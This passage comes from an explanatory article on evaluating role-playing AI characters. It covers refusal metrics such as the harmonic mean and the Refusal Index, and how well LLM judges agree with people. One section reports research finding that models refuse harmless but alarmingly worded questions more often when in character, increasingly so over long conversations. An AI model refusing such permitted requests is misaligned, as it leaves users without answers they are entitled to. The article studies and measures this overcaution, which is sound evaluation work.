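| Always declines | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Declines too often | 30 | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| Balanced | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A Shakespeare character that declines every question, even about *Hamlet*, scores 50% under a plain mean and 0% under the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean also ranks the balanced model above the one that declines too often. However, it treats answering too much and declining too much as equally serious, which won't suit every product. In a murder mystery, a character who reveals something they shouldn't know can ruin the game. For a companion character, repeatedly forgetting its own life is worse than occasionally knowing too much.

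Over-refusal can also grow during a conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight characters, including the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At several points they inserted questions from a safety test, some harmless but alarmingly worded, such as how to kill a Python script. From the start, the models refused harmless questions more often in character than without a role. When the conversation was an interview about the character's life, these refusals became more frequent as it went on.

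The increase was especially clear for questions that probed for information about public figures or fictional people. These refusals were on safety grounds, so the increase doesn't show that the characters claimed ignorance more often. But a user who is refused an answer about a fictional person may not know why, and most role-playing tests would miss the change because they use a single question in a fresh conversation.

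### Why the Refusal Index doesn't fit characters

Researchers who study ordinary factual questions object to combined scores for a different reason. A developer can change the scores just by telling the model to be more cautious, even if the model gets no better at choosing which questions to decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index to measure only how well a model makes that choice.

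For each question i, let rᵢ be the probability that the model refuses and wᵢ the probability that its answer would be wrong. The index is the correlation between the rankings of the questions on these two measures:

Refusal Index = Corr(Rank(rᵢ), Rank(wᵢ))

A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse questions it is more likely to get wrong, and a score of 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

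Estimating these probabilities directly would take many replies to each question, so Pan and colleagues use two rounds:

1. The model answers a set of factual questions and may decline any of them.
2. It gets the questions it declined again, with instructions to answer every one.
3. The researchers count how many of its answers were wrong, both among the questions it had declined and among the rest.
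4. They assume that each question has a hidden tendency to be refused and a hidden difficulty, which follow bell curves with a correlation ρ. They find the ρ that best fits the counts and convert it with the formula (6 ÷ π) × arcsin(ρ ÷ 2).

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and, when made to answer them, gets 35 wrong. It also gets 15 wrong among the 50 it chose to answer. When a model declines half the questions and would get half of them wrong, as here, the best fit has a simple form. If p is the share of all questions that it both declined and got wrong, then

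ρ = sin(2π(p − 0.25)) = sin(2π × 0.10) ≈ 0.59

and the Refusal Index is about 0.57. If the model had declined at random, about 25 of the 50 would have been wrong, and the index would be 0.

Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts encouraging different amounts of caution. The index varied by 9% of its mean on average, compared with 22% for a common score based on a harmonic mean. Across the models compared, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily much better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly.

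The Refusal Index can't simply be applied to role-play, because it measures refusals against the model's own errors. A model might be asked 50 questions about modern technology, all of which it could answer, and 50 about Shakespeare's life, of which it would get 20 wrong. If it played Shakespeare perfectly, it would decline the first 50 and attempt the rest. Because it would decline only questions it could answer, its score would be close to −1, the worst possible. If it ignored the role, answered the technology questions and declined obscure ones about Shakespeare's life, it would score much higher.

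Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not suit other kinds of refusal, such as safety refusals. For role-play, the second measure would instead need to be whether the question is outside the character's knowledge. If a model playing Shakespeare declined 35 of 50 out-of-scope questions and 15 of 50 answerable ones, the same calculation would give 0.57. It wouldn't need the second round, because people would label the questions in advance.

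Such an index might help a developer tell whether a new prompt had improved a character's judgement or only made it decline more. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would be as stable as the original. It also couldn't replace the other scores, because it would count the flat refusal and the remark about cannon as the same, and because users notice how often a character refuses as well as how well it chooses when to refuse.

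### How far judges agree with people

These scores depend on judge models applying the rules as people would. The next table compares how several studies checked this. The first two covered refusals and corrections, while the others covered role-playing more broadly.

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the reply handled an error properly, yes or no | Close to 100% of 200 replies |
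| Bai and colleagues | Whether the reply abstained, answered or did both | 96.3% of 162 replies |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Several things, including 1-to-5 ratings and refusals | Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on 250 ratings |
| Wu and colleagues | Which of two replies was better, from 1 to 5 | Average correlation of 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the judge |

The pass-or-fail judgments seem more reliable, but the figures are not directly comparable. Simple agreement can look high when most replies are easy. If people pass 95 of 100 replies and the judge passes all 100, they agree 95% of the time, yet the judge has missed every failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

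κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0

The kappa of 0.65 that Luz de Araujo and colleagues report is therefore better than it looks next to a figure of 96%. But one of the researchers gave all the human ratings, and the kappa combines several tasks. Only a fifth of the ratings were of role-play lines, which were scored on three 1-to-5 scales for the character's knowledge, the character's style and staying in role.

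Correlations have a different weakness, since a judge that scored every reply one point higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. In Wu and colleagues' check, the judges' agreement with people also depended on which quality they were scoring. GPT-4.1's correlation with people was highest for how well the reply used its context (0.71) and lowest for the character's reasoning (0.56). Its average correlation was higher than that of either DeepSeek model they tried, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of scale.

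*Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores ten models from 1 to 7 on how well their characters keep to their own knowledge and skills, once automatically and once with human raters. Scores for five of the models are below.

| Model | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| SimsChat, their own model | 6.19 | 6.20 |
| GPT-4 | 5.70 | 5.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.36 | 5.50 |
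| Llama 3 8B | 5.15 | 4.32 |
| CharacterGLM | 5.01 | 4.12 |

The automatic scores and the human ratings put the same five models at the top in the same order, so the automatic scores were good enough to find the best ones. But they rated the weaker models too highly. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 was 0.55 points on the automatic scores and 1.23 in the human ratings. The human ratings put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only 0.05 apart, a difference that is hard to interpret on a seven-point scale.

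In *From Facts to Insights*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) averaged three ratings from GPT-5.1 for each reply, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove any consistent bias the judge may have, such as a preference for talkative characters.

Another option is to train a judge on people's ratings. Ahn and colleagues note that such judges agree with people better than GPT-4 does, but that it is unclear whether they work for characters who weren't in their training data. They also checked their own results with AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to measure whether texts are factually consistent. Their remedy improved GPT-4o's score on this measure too, from 26.78 to 33.58, which is more reassuring than three verdicts from the same judge because the two judges are so different.

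A judge that agrees with people on nearly every reply may still be wrong about the types of reply that matter here. A random sample of 200 replies could contain only a handful of denials that leak, and missing all of them would barely lower the overall agreement rate. Researchers could have people label extra examples of evasions, flat refusals and denials that leak, then report how often the judge agrees with those labels for each type.
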